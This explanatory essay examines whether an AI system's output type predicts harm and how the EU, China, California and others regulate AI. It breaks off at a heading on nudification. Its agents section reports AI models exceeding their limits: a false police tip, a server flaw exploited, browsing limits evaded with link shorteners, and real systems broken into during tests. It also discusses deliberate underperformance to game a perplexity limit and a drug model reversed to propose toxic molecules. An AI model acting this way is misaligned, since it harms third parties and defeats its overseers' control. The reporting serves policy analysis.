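For deception and sexual imagery, the weak version of the claim holds up well, because a score or a face match cannot be used to impersonate someone or make a sexual image of them. Companies should expect attempts to make sexual images of real people when they add an image generator to a product, and complaints about unfair refusals when they add a scoring model. Li and colleagues also found that, within generative AI, hallucination was a common cause of incidents involving text, while malicious use was the most common cause of those involving images, video and audio.

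The match between type of system and type of harm is looser than these examples suggest. Harms to people's autonomy, which include impersonation, were the most common both in the incidents that Li and colleagues studied and in the earlier study of all kinds of AI. Different types of system also often contribute to the same harm. Marsh argues in *Sexualized images on X* that the problem of AI-generated sexual images on the network goes much further than Grok, and a platform's ranking affects how many people see them.

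### Does it predict how severe the harm is?

Going by recorded cases, generative systems do not cause worse harm than recognition and scoring systems. Some victims of generative systems have lost $40,000 or more, and others have been sexually humiliated in front of strangers. Victims of recognition and scoring systems have lost six months of freedom, lost their homes, or spent their children's early years in debt. The Dutch state has spent several times as much on the childcare benefits scandal as the total AI-related losses reported to the FBI for 2025. The Dutch sum covers years of compensation and the FBI figure covers one year's losses in one country, but the comparison gives no reason to think that scoring systems do less damage.

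People who rank generative AI as more dangerous can reply that past cases are a poor guide to rare disasters. Suppose ordinary fraud costs $1 billion every year, and each year there is also a 1-in-200 chance of an attack that would cost $200 billion. Both have an expected cost of $1 billion a year, but there is a 95% chance (0.995¹⁰) of ten years without such an attack, so an incident database would most likely show only the fraud. This is a good reason to look at tests as well as incidents.

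GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network every time, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, although both are generative systems. The difference was the models' ability, which makes this a weaker argument for sorting by output type. Outputs other than new text and code could also contribute to a catastrophe. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported that American missiles were on their way, apparently because its satellites had registered sunlight on clouds as launches. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. The system was not AI in the modern sense and had only a few possible outputs, but one of them could have helped to start a nuclear war.

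Severity also varies widely among generative systems, and most of what they produce is harmless. The 1,526 conversations that Fontana and colleagues confirmed came from a sample of 2,039,067 public exchanges with Grok, or about one in 1,300. They cite earlier work showing that people mostly ask Grok for information or fact-checks. The rate leaves out other problems, such as wrong answers.

Companies' choices explain some of the variation. Grok's output changed from day to day as the rules changed on who could request images and what they could request. According to Vergnolle, internal documents put its safety team at two or three people for most of 2025, and none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok.

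A model's size is a poor guide to how much it can harm one person. Before Grok, the best-known source of sexual deepfakes was the forum MrDeepFakes, which held 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023, according to Conger and colleagues. Every tool that Li and colleagues could identify behind a fake nude ran on an open-source model such as Stable Diffusion, which people can download and adapt. An app built on such a model would fail every test of hacking or biology skills, but it does more harm to a teenager whose classmates use it on her school photo than the far more capable chatbot that helps with her homework.

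## Can a modern AI system be assigned to one output type?

A chatbot that writes a story for a teenager can also grade her essay, pick the best of her three drafts and clean up a scan of her notes. Sorted by output type, it would count as a generative, scoring, recommendation and enhancement system all at once. A rule based on output type requires assigning each system one type before it goes into service. This is often hard because engineers can turn one type into another with little work.

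### From generator to classifier

A model that estimates how probable an input is under each label can also choose the label. Bayes' rule gives the conversion:

p(y|x) ∝ p(x|y) × p(y)

Here x is the input and y is the label. A naive Bayes spam filter uses this rule to turn the frequency of "prize" in each kind of email into a probability of spam.

In 2023 researchers at Carnegie Mellon University did the same with Stable Diffusion, an image generator, in *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier*. They added noise to a photo, had the program estimate the noise once for each possible caption, and chose the caption that gave the smallest error. It recognised objects quite well without further training, though models built for recognition were better.

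An easier way to get a score from a language model is to ask it a question. Given an email and the question "Is this spam? Answer yes or no", the model assigns a probability to every word that could come next. If "yes" gets 60%, "no" gets 20% and other words share the rest, ignoring the other words gives a spam score of 0.6/0.8, or 75%. This makes a chatbot into a scoring system without changing the model.

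A language model generates text through a series of small classifications. At each step, it picks one item from a fixed vocabulary of perhaps 100,000 words and word fragments, much as a spam filter picks one of two labels. An essay takes about a thousand of these choices in a row. Although each choice has a bounded set of outcomes, the essay does not, so the argument that bounded outputs are safer depends on how many choices a system makes and whether they build on each other.

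### From scorer to part of a generator

A scoring system cannot write or draw, but it can choose among things another program proposes. Suppose a program proposes a million molecules for a new drug, and one in 1,000 has the property the chemists want. A scoring system used as a filter passes 90% of the molecules with that property and 1% of the rest.

| | With the property | Without it | Share with the property |
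|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed | 1,000 | 999,000 | 0.1% |
| Passed by the filter | 900 | 9,990 | 8.3% |

The filter has raised the share of useful molecules about 83-fold, so chemists now need to test about 12 molecules to find one that works, instead of about 1,000.

Face search has a similarly low share of correct candidates, about 4% in the earlier example. A detective who arrests every candidate will jail mostly innocent people, while a chemist with an 8% success rate can discard the failures with little loss. A scorer too weak to support a decision about one person can therefore be very useful for finding things.

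Improving the filter can help as much as improving the generator. If the filter wrongly passed only 0.1% of useless molecules, 47% of the molecules that passed would have the property. A generator ten times as good, with one useful proposal in 100, would get almost the same result (48%) with the old filter. A rule that examined only the generator would miss increases in the pair's capability that came from a better filter.

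These figures depend on the filter's error rates holding for whatever molecules the generator proposes. The rates may not hold, particularly if the generator learns from the filter's scores and finds useless molecules that score well. If the filter wrongly passed 10% of useless molecules instead of 1%, the gain would fall from 83-fold to about 9-fold.

Developers also use scorers to train generators. They commonly train a scorer on people's ratings of chatbot answers, then adjust the chatbot over many rounds until its answers score higher. The finished product usually doesn't include the scorer, but its answers still reflect the scorer's influence.

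### A toxicity predictor in reverse

Drug companies use models that predict whether a molecule will be toxic, so they can discard dangerous candidates early. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, used such a model to steer a molecule generator away from toxic designs. While preparing a conference talk about misuse, its researchers tried rewarding toxicity instead of penalising it.

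*Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and Invernizzi, 2022) reports that the software then proposed about 40,000 molecules it rated as highly toxic, including known chemical weapons. This took less than six hours, according to Tech Brew (2022). These were computer predictions, and the researchers did not make any of the molecules. Making a chemical weapon also requires materials, equipment and skill that a list of molecules does not provide.

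King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) describes the paper as a "wake-up call" for drug companies, which the researchers thought were paying too little attention to this risk. They suggested that companies give outsiders controlled online access to such models instead of releasing them freely, and proposed a hotline for reporting suspected misuse.

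The toxicity predictor returned only a score, whether it was used normally to make the generator safer or in reverse to make it dangerous. An exemption based on output type, for systems that only score, would have covered both uses. Strict rules for all toxicity predictors would be no better, because they would burden a tool that keeps poisons out of medicines.

### Generative models that score and rank

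Many organisations already use generative models for jobs that discriminative models used to do. Jennifer Wang and colleagues give hiring, lending and housing as examples, and note that these uses raise the same concerns as older scoring systems. In 2024 Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan at the University of Washington used language models to compare more than 500 CVs with job descriptions, changing the names on the CVs. The models favoured names associated with white people in 85% of cases and names associated with women in 11%. Each model turned the documents into lists of numbers without writing any text, and the researchers ranked the CVs by how close their numbers were to those of the job description.

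Content moderation is harder to classify. In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a language model that reads a platform's written policy and a user's post, writes out its reasoning and gives a verdict. Although the model does the same work either way, the system delivers new text and a label if the platform shows the reasoning to its moderators, and only a label if the platform keeps just the verdict.

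Some feeds now use generative models too. In 2025 the Chinese video company Kuaishou described OneRec, a system that gives every video a short code. The model takes the codes of the videos a user has watched and generates the codes of the ones to show next, as a language model generates words. Watch time rose by 1.6% in Kuaishou's test. In January 2026 X published code for a feed that ranks posts with a neural network adapted from Grok. Both systems are generative in the mathematical sense, but they show users a ranked selection of existing videos and posts, so their output type is recommendation.

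### Speech recognition that invents sentences

Speech recognition systems should be among the easiest to classify, because they are meant to transcribe what is said in a recording. But OpenAI's Whisper, released in 2022, sometimes adds sentences that nobody spoke.

Whisper produces a transcript one word fragment at a time, basing each fragment on the sound and on the text it has already transcribed. During a pause the sound contains almost no information, so the earlier text has more influence, and the system can add plausible words that nobody said.

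In *Careless Whisper* (2024), Allison Koenecke and colleagues tested the 2023 version of Whisper on 13,140 short recordings of people with and without aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole invented phrases or sentences, and 38% of these inventions were harmful, for example because they added violence. Speakers with long pauses were more likely to be affected, which puts people with aphasia at a disadvantage. The researchers found no similar inventions when they ran the problem recordings through competing services.

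At an error rate of 1% per recording, the transcript of a ten-minute medical appointment made up of 60 such recordings would have a 45% chance of containing invented text (1 − 0.99⁶⁰), if the errors were independent. The Associated Press reported in October 2024 that a medical transcription tool based on Whisper had handled about 7 million appointments, and that its maker, Nabla, deleted the original audio. Doctors therefore could not check a doubtful sentence against the recording.

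Those measurements describe an old version. Newer work has focused on recordings without speech, where any transcribed words are invented. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) identified the parts of the network most responsible for these inventions and retrained only those. This cut the inventions by more than 80% and raised the error rate on ordinary speech by less than 0.1 percentage points. The problem is still the same kind of failure as invented legal citations, even though any sort by output type would put Whisper in the "safe" class.

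### A general model that designs proteins

OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) reports that the company's general-purpose models can design proteins by reasoning and writing code, a task biologists normally do with specialised software. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026), gives the laboratory results.

In the first experiment, GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins, each meant to attach to one of five target proteins. Specialised models then supplied the sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, and selected the candidates for testing. Of the 322 designs tested, 35 (10.9%) attached to their target, including at least one for each of the five targets. RFdiffusion, a specialised design model, had a 19% success rate in its original paper, but the two rates come from separate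 experiments and are only roughly comparable.

The 10.9% success rate is for a generator and a filter together. Without the success rate of unselected designs, nobody can work out how much each contributed. By the arithmetic above, a poor generator with a very good filter could produce the same figure as a good generator with a poor filter.

The second experiment began with antibodies, the proteins that the immune system uses to recognise targets, and changed parts of them. Of 182 redesigned sequences for small antibodies, 128 (70%) attached to the target. Of 272 altered fragments of antibodies used as medicines, 179 (66%) still did. Success rates were higher than in the first experiment, probably because these proteins already worked. One family of models thus produced two types of output, new content in the first experiment and altered copies of an input in the second.

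The models are also improving. On MotifBench, a computer test of designing a protein around a given feature, 43.7% of the designs from OpenAI's newest internal model met the requirements, against 27.8% for RFdiffusion. GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion. A biologist who asks GPT-6.2 for a protein gets text, because an amino acid sequence is a string of letters. The same model also writes text to take over simulated company networks and answer homework questions. Its output type was already text before anyone tested these abilities, and it doesn't indicate any of them.

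### Agents

An agent is a system that carries out a task in several steps using tools such as a web browser. Its developer gives the model a list of tools and a format for calling them. When the model writes a line in that format, an ordinary program runs the tool and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. The model outputs only text, but some of that text makes the program fill in forms, run software or spend money.

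In July 2026 Anthropic was running an automated test in which its model Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Claude filled in the tip form, claiming to have seen someone "matching the description" near the scene. The page had no description of the killer, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) notes. Anthropic had told the model never to log in, make purchases, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not forbidden submitting forms.

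The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them in October. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the department then found it in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to investigators. The police called the delay unacceptable.

If Claude had written the same sentence in a chat window, it would have been a trivial falsehood. The false sentence could have wasted detectives' time or cast suspicion on an innocent person only because the software around the model could submit it.

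The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude also used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, reached data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic calls most of these behaviours "persistence", meaning the model works around an obstacle when it should stop. It judged the real-world impact minimal and switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour.

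Anthropic considers four other incidents more serious. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during hacking tests. The models were told in the test instructions that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. They also lacked the safeguards Anthropic puts on its public versions, as is usual in such tests.

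Anthropic found three of the incidents in a search of about 141,000 transcripts, and the fourth in August among transcripts that this search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. The first stage of that wider search flagged only 9.2 million transcripts for possible internet access, so four in 481 million is not the rate of break-ins for agents on the internet. Anthropic also carried out the searches itself.

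The commands in those four tests would have been harmless in a real simulation. Whether they attacked anyone depended on a network setting outside the model's output, so a reader could not have classified their effect from the output alone.

A finer list of output types partly solves this. *A First-Principles Based Risk Assessment Framework and the IEEE P3396 Standard* divides what generative AI produces into simulated perceptions (such as fake video), knowledge, decisions or plans, and "control tokens" (including passwords and commands that operate a system). The false tip contains a claim about the world, which is knowledge, and a command to submit it, which is a control token. The framework allows such overlaps and recommends that organisations deploying these systems run AI-written code in a sealed environment and review the AI's actions before they affect real systems. The control-token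 category fits agents much better than "text" does. But a line of code operates a system only if something runs it, so anyone classifying an output still needs to know what the output is connected to.

### Does training settle the class?

One reply is to classify a model by how its developers trained it. Jennifer Wang and colleagues argue that a generative model later adapted to a prediction task is still generative. Developers of predictive systems usually build a new model for each task, whereas people adapting a generative model adjust an existing one and need not know how it was built. The adapted model also keeps the general internal representation of language that lets it do other tasks.

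Classifying an AI model by how it was trained solves much of the problem of assigning it to one class. The class doesn't change when a user asks for a label instead of a story, and two people with access to the developer's records should usually agree on it before release. A bank can't move a language model out of the generative class by limiting its answers to "approve" and "deny".

But this answer no longer sorts systems by output type. A language model adapted to score loan applications and an old-fashioned credit score may reject the same applicant for the same bad reason, yet they would be in different classes. Jennifer Wang and colleagues accept this because they want rules for such decisions to depend on how a system is used. Their classes are meant to explain why the two are hard to test in the same way, not to rank systems by danger.

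Some models also fit the training test badly. Jennifer Wang and colleagues point out that BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, learned by filling in missing words, as generative models do, yet it does not produce fluent text. OpenAI trained Whisper on recordings paired with transcripts, so it had a specific task and right answers to reproduce, as predictive systems do. Yet it invents sentences, which a language model limited to answering "approve" or "deny" cannot do.

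The test also applies to single models, but many products combine several. The toxicity predictor would count as predictive because it learned from known answers, whether it was used to filter out poisons or to find them. An agent would be in the same class whether it had a browser, a bank account or no tools.

Training records can also hide a model's origins. A lender could have a language model judge 100,000 old applications and train a simple scoring formula on those judgments. The formula would count as predictive because it has a specific task and labelled examples, but it would reproduce many of the language model's mistakes. A regulator would notice the language model's role only by asking who or what supplied the labels.

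## How do rules based on output, capability and use decide what to regulate?

If a lender copies a language model's judgments into a simple formula, its system no longer counts as generative, even though the same people get loans. Lawmakers therefore need to be careful in choosing a rule's trigger, the condition that decides which systems or companies must follow the rule. Even strict duties don't help people harmed by a system that doesn't meet that condition.

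In *Defining the Scope of AI Regulations* (2023), Jonas Schuett says a rule should neither catch harmless systems nor miss harmful ones. Its scope should also be precise, easy to understand, practical to apply and flexible enough to last. He argues that no definition of "AI" meets the most important of these requirements, so lawmakers should instead name the sources of the risk they want to reduce. His examples are a technical approach, an application such as facial recognition, and a capability such as acting on the physical world. He does not list output type, but many rules use it.

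Few laws rely on only one kind of trigger. The EU's AI Act uses all three, and its provisions start to apply on different dates. The table includes the changes made by the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law in force since 27 July 2026.

| Part of the AI Act | Main trigger | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Eight original bans | Mostly use | February 2025 |
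| Duties for general-purpose models | Range of abilities, estimated from output and training compute | August 2025 |
| Transparency duties | Mostly output | August 2026 |
| Ban on systems that make intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material | Output, purpose and safeguards | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for high-risk uses on a list | Use | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products | Use | 2 August 2028 |

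### China's rules on recommendation, synthesis and generation

China has three sets of rules that start from what a system delivers.

| Rules | In force since | Coverage | Some of the duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | 1 March 2022 | Online services that use algorithms to generate, recommend, rank, filter or dispatch | Explain the service, let users turn personalisation off, avoid designs that lead to addiction |
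| Deep synthesis | 10 January 2023 | Online services that generate or edit text, sound, images, video or virtual scenes | Verify users' identities, mark content, prompt users to get consent before editing someone's face or voice |
| Generative AI | 15 August 2023 | Services that generate content for the public | Use lawful training data, work to prevent discrimination, label content |

The recommendation rules (*Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions*, translated by Toner, Creemers and Webster, 2022) cover not only feeds but also software that assigns jobs to workers. Platforms that use this software must protect the workers' pay and rest time. Platforms also may not charge customers unreasonably different prices based on their habits. The rules probably don't cover a welfare office's risk score, because they apply to online services that provide information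 to users.

The type of algorithm a service uses brings it under these rules, but its reach matters too. Services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must register with the authorities within ten working days and undergo a security assessment. Regulators are also supposed to grade services by their number of users, the importance of their data and how far they interfere with users' behaviour. Webster notes that the final version dropped the draft's ban on "discriminatory or biased user tags".

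Under China's deep synthesis rules, an online photo sharpener is subject to the same rules as a face-swapping app, because the definition of deep synthesis includes "image generation, enhancement, or restoration". That wording comes from the English text in AGORA, a database of AI laws, titled *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022). The official Chinese text, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定* (2022), names the same three techniques.

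The two would not always need the same label. Providers must add an unobtrusive mark to everything their users generate or edit, but a conspicuous label only when the service might mislead the public, for example by imitating a voice or significantly altering the information in a picture. A sharpened holiday photo would probably need only the unobtrusive mark.

The generative AI rules reuse parts of the earlier ones. Under the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (AGORA, 2023), providers must label content as the deep synthesis rules require and register under the recommendation rules. They must also take steps against discrimination on grounds including race, sex, age and health. The measures cover only services to the public, so they do not apply to a company that uses a language model internally to rank job applicants.

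### Transparency duties in the EU

Article 50 of the AI Act sets disclosure rules for a system's output. Chatbots must tell users that they are not human, people who publish deepfakes must label them, and generated or altered content must carry marks that software can detect. These duties began to apply on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Providers whose generators were already on the market had until 2 December to add the marks.

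The marking duty exempts systems that assist with standard editing or do not substantially alter the user's material or its meaning. A tool that brightens a photo is clearly exempt, and one that adds a person to it is clearly not. An upscaler is harder to classify because it may create 15 of every 16 pixels without changing the apparent meaning. The Chinese rules have no such exemption, so the same upscaler might need a mark in China but not in the EU.

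Article 50 covers generated content, but it also applies to some systems that return only a label. Anyone who uses a system to infer people's emotions, or to sort them into categories by their faces or bodies, must tell those people that it is in use.

### Two schemes for organisations to follow voluntarily

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its *Generative AI Profile* in July 2024 as an addition to its general framework for managing AI risks. The profile covers twelve risks that generative systems create or worsen, such as invented facts, help with weapons, abusive images and harmful bias. The general framework still applies to other AI systems, so the profile does not imply that they are safe.

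*Comments on NIST's Draft Profile on Generative AI* (Murray, Schuett and colleagues, 2024) criticised the draft for mixing risks with missing safeguards and for calling hundreds of recommended actions foundational. It suggested sorting the risks by stage of development, by input (data, algorithms and computing power) or by who contributes to the harm. It also noted that the draft focused on broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The draft therefore defined "generative" partly by size and capability, which would leave out many of the small image generators that people use to make fake nudes.

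The IEEE scheme assigns duties according to the kind of information a generative system produces. For fake video and other simulated perceptions, *A First-Principles Based Risk Assessment Framework and the IEEE P3396 Standard* makes authenticity and consent the main concerns, so developers should add watermarks and the companies offering the system should ban fakes of people who have not agreed. For knowledge, the main concern is accuracy, and users share responsibility for checking important claims. For decisions, the main concerns are safety and fairness, which may require human review and a way to appeal. For commands and passwords, the main concern is security.

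The scheme starts with outputs because it separates process risks, which come from how people build and run a system, from outcome risks, which come from the system's effects. A perfectly transparent model can still produce harmful content, and a carelessly built one may do little damage. The scheme groups a loan approval written by a language model with other decisions, regardless of medium. But it covers only generative AI, so it excludes a conventional credit score used to reject the same applicant.

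### What can an output trigger do well?

An output trigger suits harms that come directly from the output, such as a viewer mistaking a fake video for a real one. Regulators can often check whether a product meets the trigger by using it, without access to the developer's records, and a label addresses the problem. For these reasons, the Chinese and European authorities both use output triggers for labelling.

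The main objection to rules based on output is that a rule written for one form of output doesn't cover the next form. China's regulators have had to keep adding rules, and the law firm Latham & Watkins describes the earlier ones as each targeting a different form of AI. In April 2026 they issued another set, which took effect on 15 July, for services that offer sustained, human-like emotional interaction (Jiang, 2026, *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction*). A chatbot that writes business letters and one that plays a devoted partner both produce text, so the new rules have to depend on what the service is for.

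Supporters of output triggers could argue that a series of narrow rules is workable if regulators can write each one quickly and reuse parts of the others, as China's have. This is a reasonable defence of labelling rules, but labels don't help someone harmed by a score or a face match. People usually don't mistake these outputs for anything else, and a label saying "AI made this" would not make them more accurate.

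### A test that joins output and computing power

The AI Act sets special duties for general-purpose models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks. Because nobody can list every task in advance, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a simpler test. A model probably counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations (single calculations) and it can generate language or turn text into images or video.

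Training compute, the total number of operations, depends mostly on the size of the model and the amount of training data. Engineers often estimate it for language models like this:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × word fragments in the training data

A model with one billion parameters reaches 10²³ operations after training on about 17 trillion word fragments. The Commission calls compute an imperfect proxy for ability, but developers can estimate compute fairly easily.

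The Commission includes output type in the test because it thinks the type of output is evidence of ability. Models use language to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and according to the guidelines "no other modality confers such a wide range of capabilities". This is a version of the weak claim about output type, but it concerns how much a model can do. The Commission does not infer that a model with another type of output is safe.

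The guidelines apply the test to several models that each took 10²⁴ operations to train.

| What developers trained the model to do | Passes the test | Counts as general-purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Predict a broad range of text | Yes | Likely |
| Transcribe speech | Yes | No |
| Sharpen images | Yes | No |
| Fill in damaged parts of images | Yes | No |
| Play chess or video games | No | No |
| Model the weather | No | No |

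The transcriber and the image tools pass the test, but the Commission excludes them if they can do only a narrow set of tasks. Passing the test creates only a starting presumption, and the outcome depends on how general the model is. Counting the image sharpener as passing is also slightly inconsistent, because the test mentions text-to-image models and a sharpener starts from a picture.

The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them, give information to companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Some open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that adapts someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. A bank that adjusts a language model to answer "approve"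 or "deny" would almost never use that much, though the Act's rules for credit decisions could still apply to it.

### Compute thresholds

Much stricter duties apply to models that might cause harm on a large scale. The AI Act presumes that a model has this "systemic risk" if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. By the formula above, a model with 100 billion parameters reaches that threshold after training on about 17 trillion word fragments. The developer of a model with systemic risk must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model for dangerous abilities, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

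The developer can argue that its model is less capable than the presumption implies. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its abilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since August 2026.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those a developer uses to refine the model later. Developers must publish a report when they release such a model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

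The law defines a catastrophic risk narrowly, as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also contribute in one of a few ways, such as helping to make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or escaping its developer's control. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties and is due to apply from January 2027.

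Supporters of compute thresholds like them because developers know how much compute a model will use before they finish training it, and regulators can check that figure against records of the chips the company used. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend the thresholds as a first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely, not as a measure of danger.

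Jennifer Wang and colleagues object that compute thresholds can miss harmful systems, such as a misinformation bot that may need very little compute, and cover harmless ones, such as a climate model that may need a lot. Some developers have also matched leading systems with much less compute, or greatly improved existing models through adjustments after training that take little compute.

The filter defence answers the complaint about climate models reasonably well, at least in the EU, where narrow models are exempt and developers can contest the presumption. It is weaker against the complaint that the rules miss models they should cover, because nobody examines a model that the filter doesn't pick out. The EU can also designate smaller models, but this helps only if someone notices them.

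### Developers' own frameworks

Rules based on capability use direct tests of what a model can do instead of a stand-in. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a framework that names dangerous abilities, sets levels for them, and states which safeguards the company will have in place when a model reaches each level. The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development.

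The 2025 version dropped persuasion, which the first version tracked. OpenAI also said it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Critics can fairly object that a company that sets its own limits can change them, and that tests may underestimate a model's capabilities if testers do not find the right prompts or the model behaves differently when tested.

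SB 53 partly addresses this. Compute and revenue determine which companies need a framework, and those companies decide which capabilities trigger safeguards. The law leaves the rest of the framework largely to the company too, but the company must publish it, so outsiders can compare versions, and the state can penalise a large developer that fails to follow its own framework.

### The dispute over perplexity

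On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on a series of limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), a report by The Next Web, describes the yardstick that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested. It is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text:

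perplexity = 1 ÷ (geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the words that actually came next)

Suppose a model predicts each of four words before reading it, and gives the correct words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. The product is 1/256 and its fourth root is 1/4, so the perplexity is the inverse, 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity, so the limits would stop companies from going below a certain value unless they showed that they had the safeguards.

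Perplexity has some advantages over compute. It measures the finished model, so it reflects better data and methods as well as bigger budgets. It is also a single number that improves gradually, whereas a test of hacking skill can't measure further progress once models answer every question correctly.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game, and that a perplexity limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for completing tasks, which can make it much better at programming without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A company close to a perplexity limit could therefore stop improving its model's predictions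 and use reinforcement learning to make it more capable.

The measure might also be easy to game because a company would want its model to look weaker than it is. The company could train the model to predict badly on the kind of text in the official test while leaving its other abilities intact. Both sides appear to agree that companies should measure capability and share the results, so their dispute is about this measure. Even a perfect version would apply only to models that predict text, not to a tumour detector or a conventional credit score.

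### Regulating the developer

Every model-based trigger has to be updated as models change. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), published by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose that lawmakers instead regulate the companies developing the most advanced AI. The rules would be triggered by a feature of the company, such as its spending on AI research and development. They would cover the company's general conduct, including security and how it uses unreleased models internally.

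Bank supervisors similarly examine whole banks as well as individual loans. An entity trigger is also hard to avoid by retraining or splitting up a model, because the company's spending still counts. SB 53 already includes an entity trigger, its revenue threshold, but the developer must also have trained a model above the compute threshold.

A small company could still release something dangerous, and a rule triggered by characteristics of the company would not cover it. Ball and Ramakrishnan are concerned with the most advanced AI, which only a few rich companies can afford to develop. Their proposal isn't meant for welfare offices or police departments, which buy ordinary software and spend little on AI research.

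### Bans and high-risk uses in the EU

Six of the AI Act's eight original bans concern recognition or scoring. They prohibit social scoring, predicting from someone's profile or personality alone that they will commit a crime, and indiscriminately collecting faces from the internet to build recognition databases. They also prohibit inferring emotions at work or school, sorting people by sensitive traits such as religion using their faces or bodies, and most live face recognition by police in public places. The other two, on harmful manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people, apply to any type of output. European lawmakers evidently did not consider labels and scores inherently safe.

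The tier below the bans is a list of high-risk uses, which covers AI for biometric identification, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as benefits and credit, policing, migration, and courts and elections. AI that performs a safety function in a regulated product, such as a lift or medical device, can also be high-risk. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep records, design the system so that people can oversee it, and show that it meets the requirements before selling it. For remote face identification, at least two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though national law can waive this for the police.

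None of the high-risk duties apply yet. They were due in August 2026 for listed uses and in August 2027 for products, but Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI nudifier apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) reports an agreement to move these dates to December 2027 and August 2028. The European Parliament and Council say in the amending law that technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time, which made compliance more burdensome than expected.

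### Who decides what a system is for?

Whether high-risk duties apply depends heavily on the use the provider intends. The AI Act defines "intended purpose" as the use that the provider describes in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents, according to *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke. The 2026 amendment takes the same approach to AI in products, which has a safety function only if the provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. Features meant solely for convenience or efficiency don't count, but a part whose failure would endanger people is still a safety component.

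A provider can also argue that a system on the list isn't high-risk, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task or improves work that a person has already finished. The second exception resembles the idea that enhancement is safer than creation. However, a system on the list that profiles people is always high-risk.

Companies could take advantage of these definitions by understating what a product does. The Act makes this harder by requiring a provider that claims an exception to document its reasons. A customer that puts a system to a new high-risk use also takes on the provider's duties.

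The Act does not apply to AI developed solely for scientific research or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A military targeting system is therefore exempt because of how it is used, which is also why a hiring tool is high-risk.

The IEEE paper raises a different objection, that categories such as "AI in education" are too broad and don't account for how a system causes harm. Schools use both timetable planners and exam graders, for example, but only the grader can lead to a student losing a university place. The criticism applies less to the Act's list, which names specific tasks such as deciding on admissions and evaluating students. A detailed list can miss new uses, so the Commission has the power to add to it.

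### The ban on "nudification"

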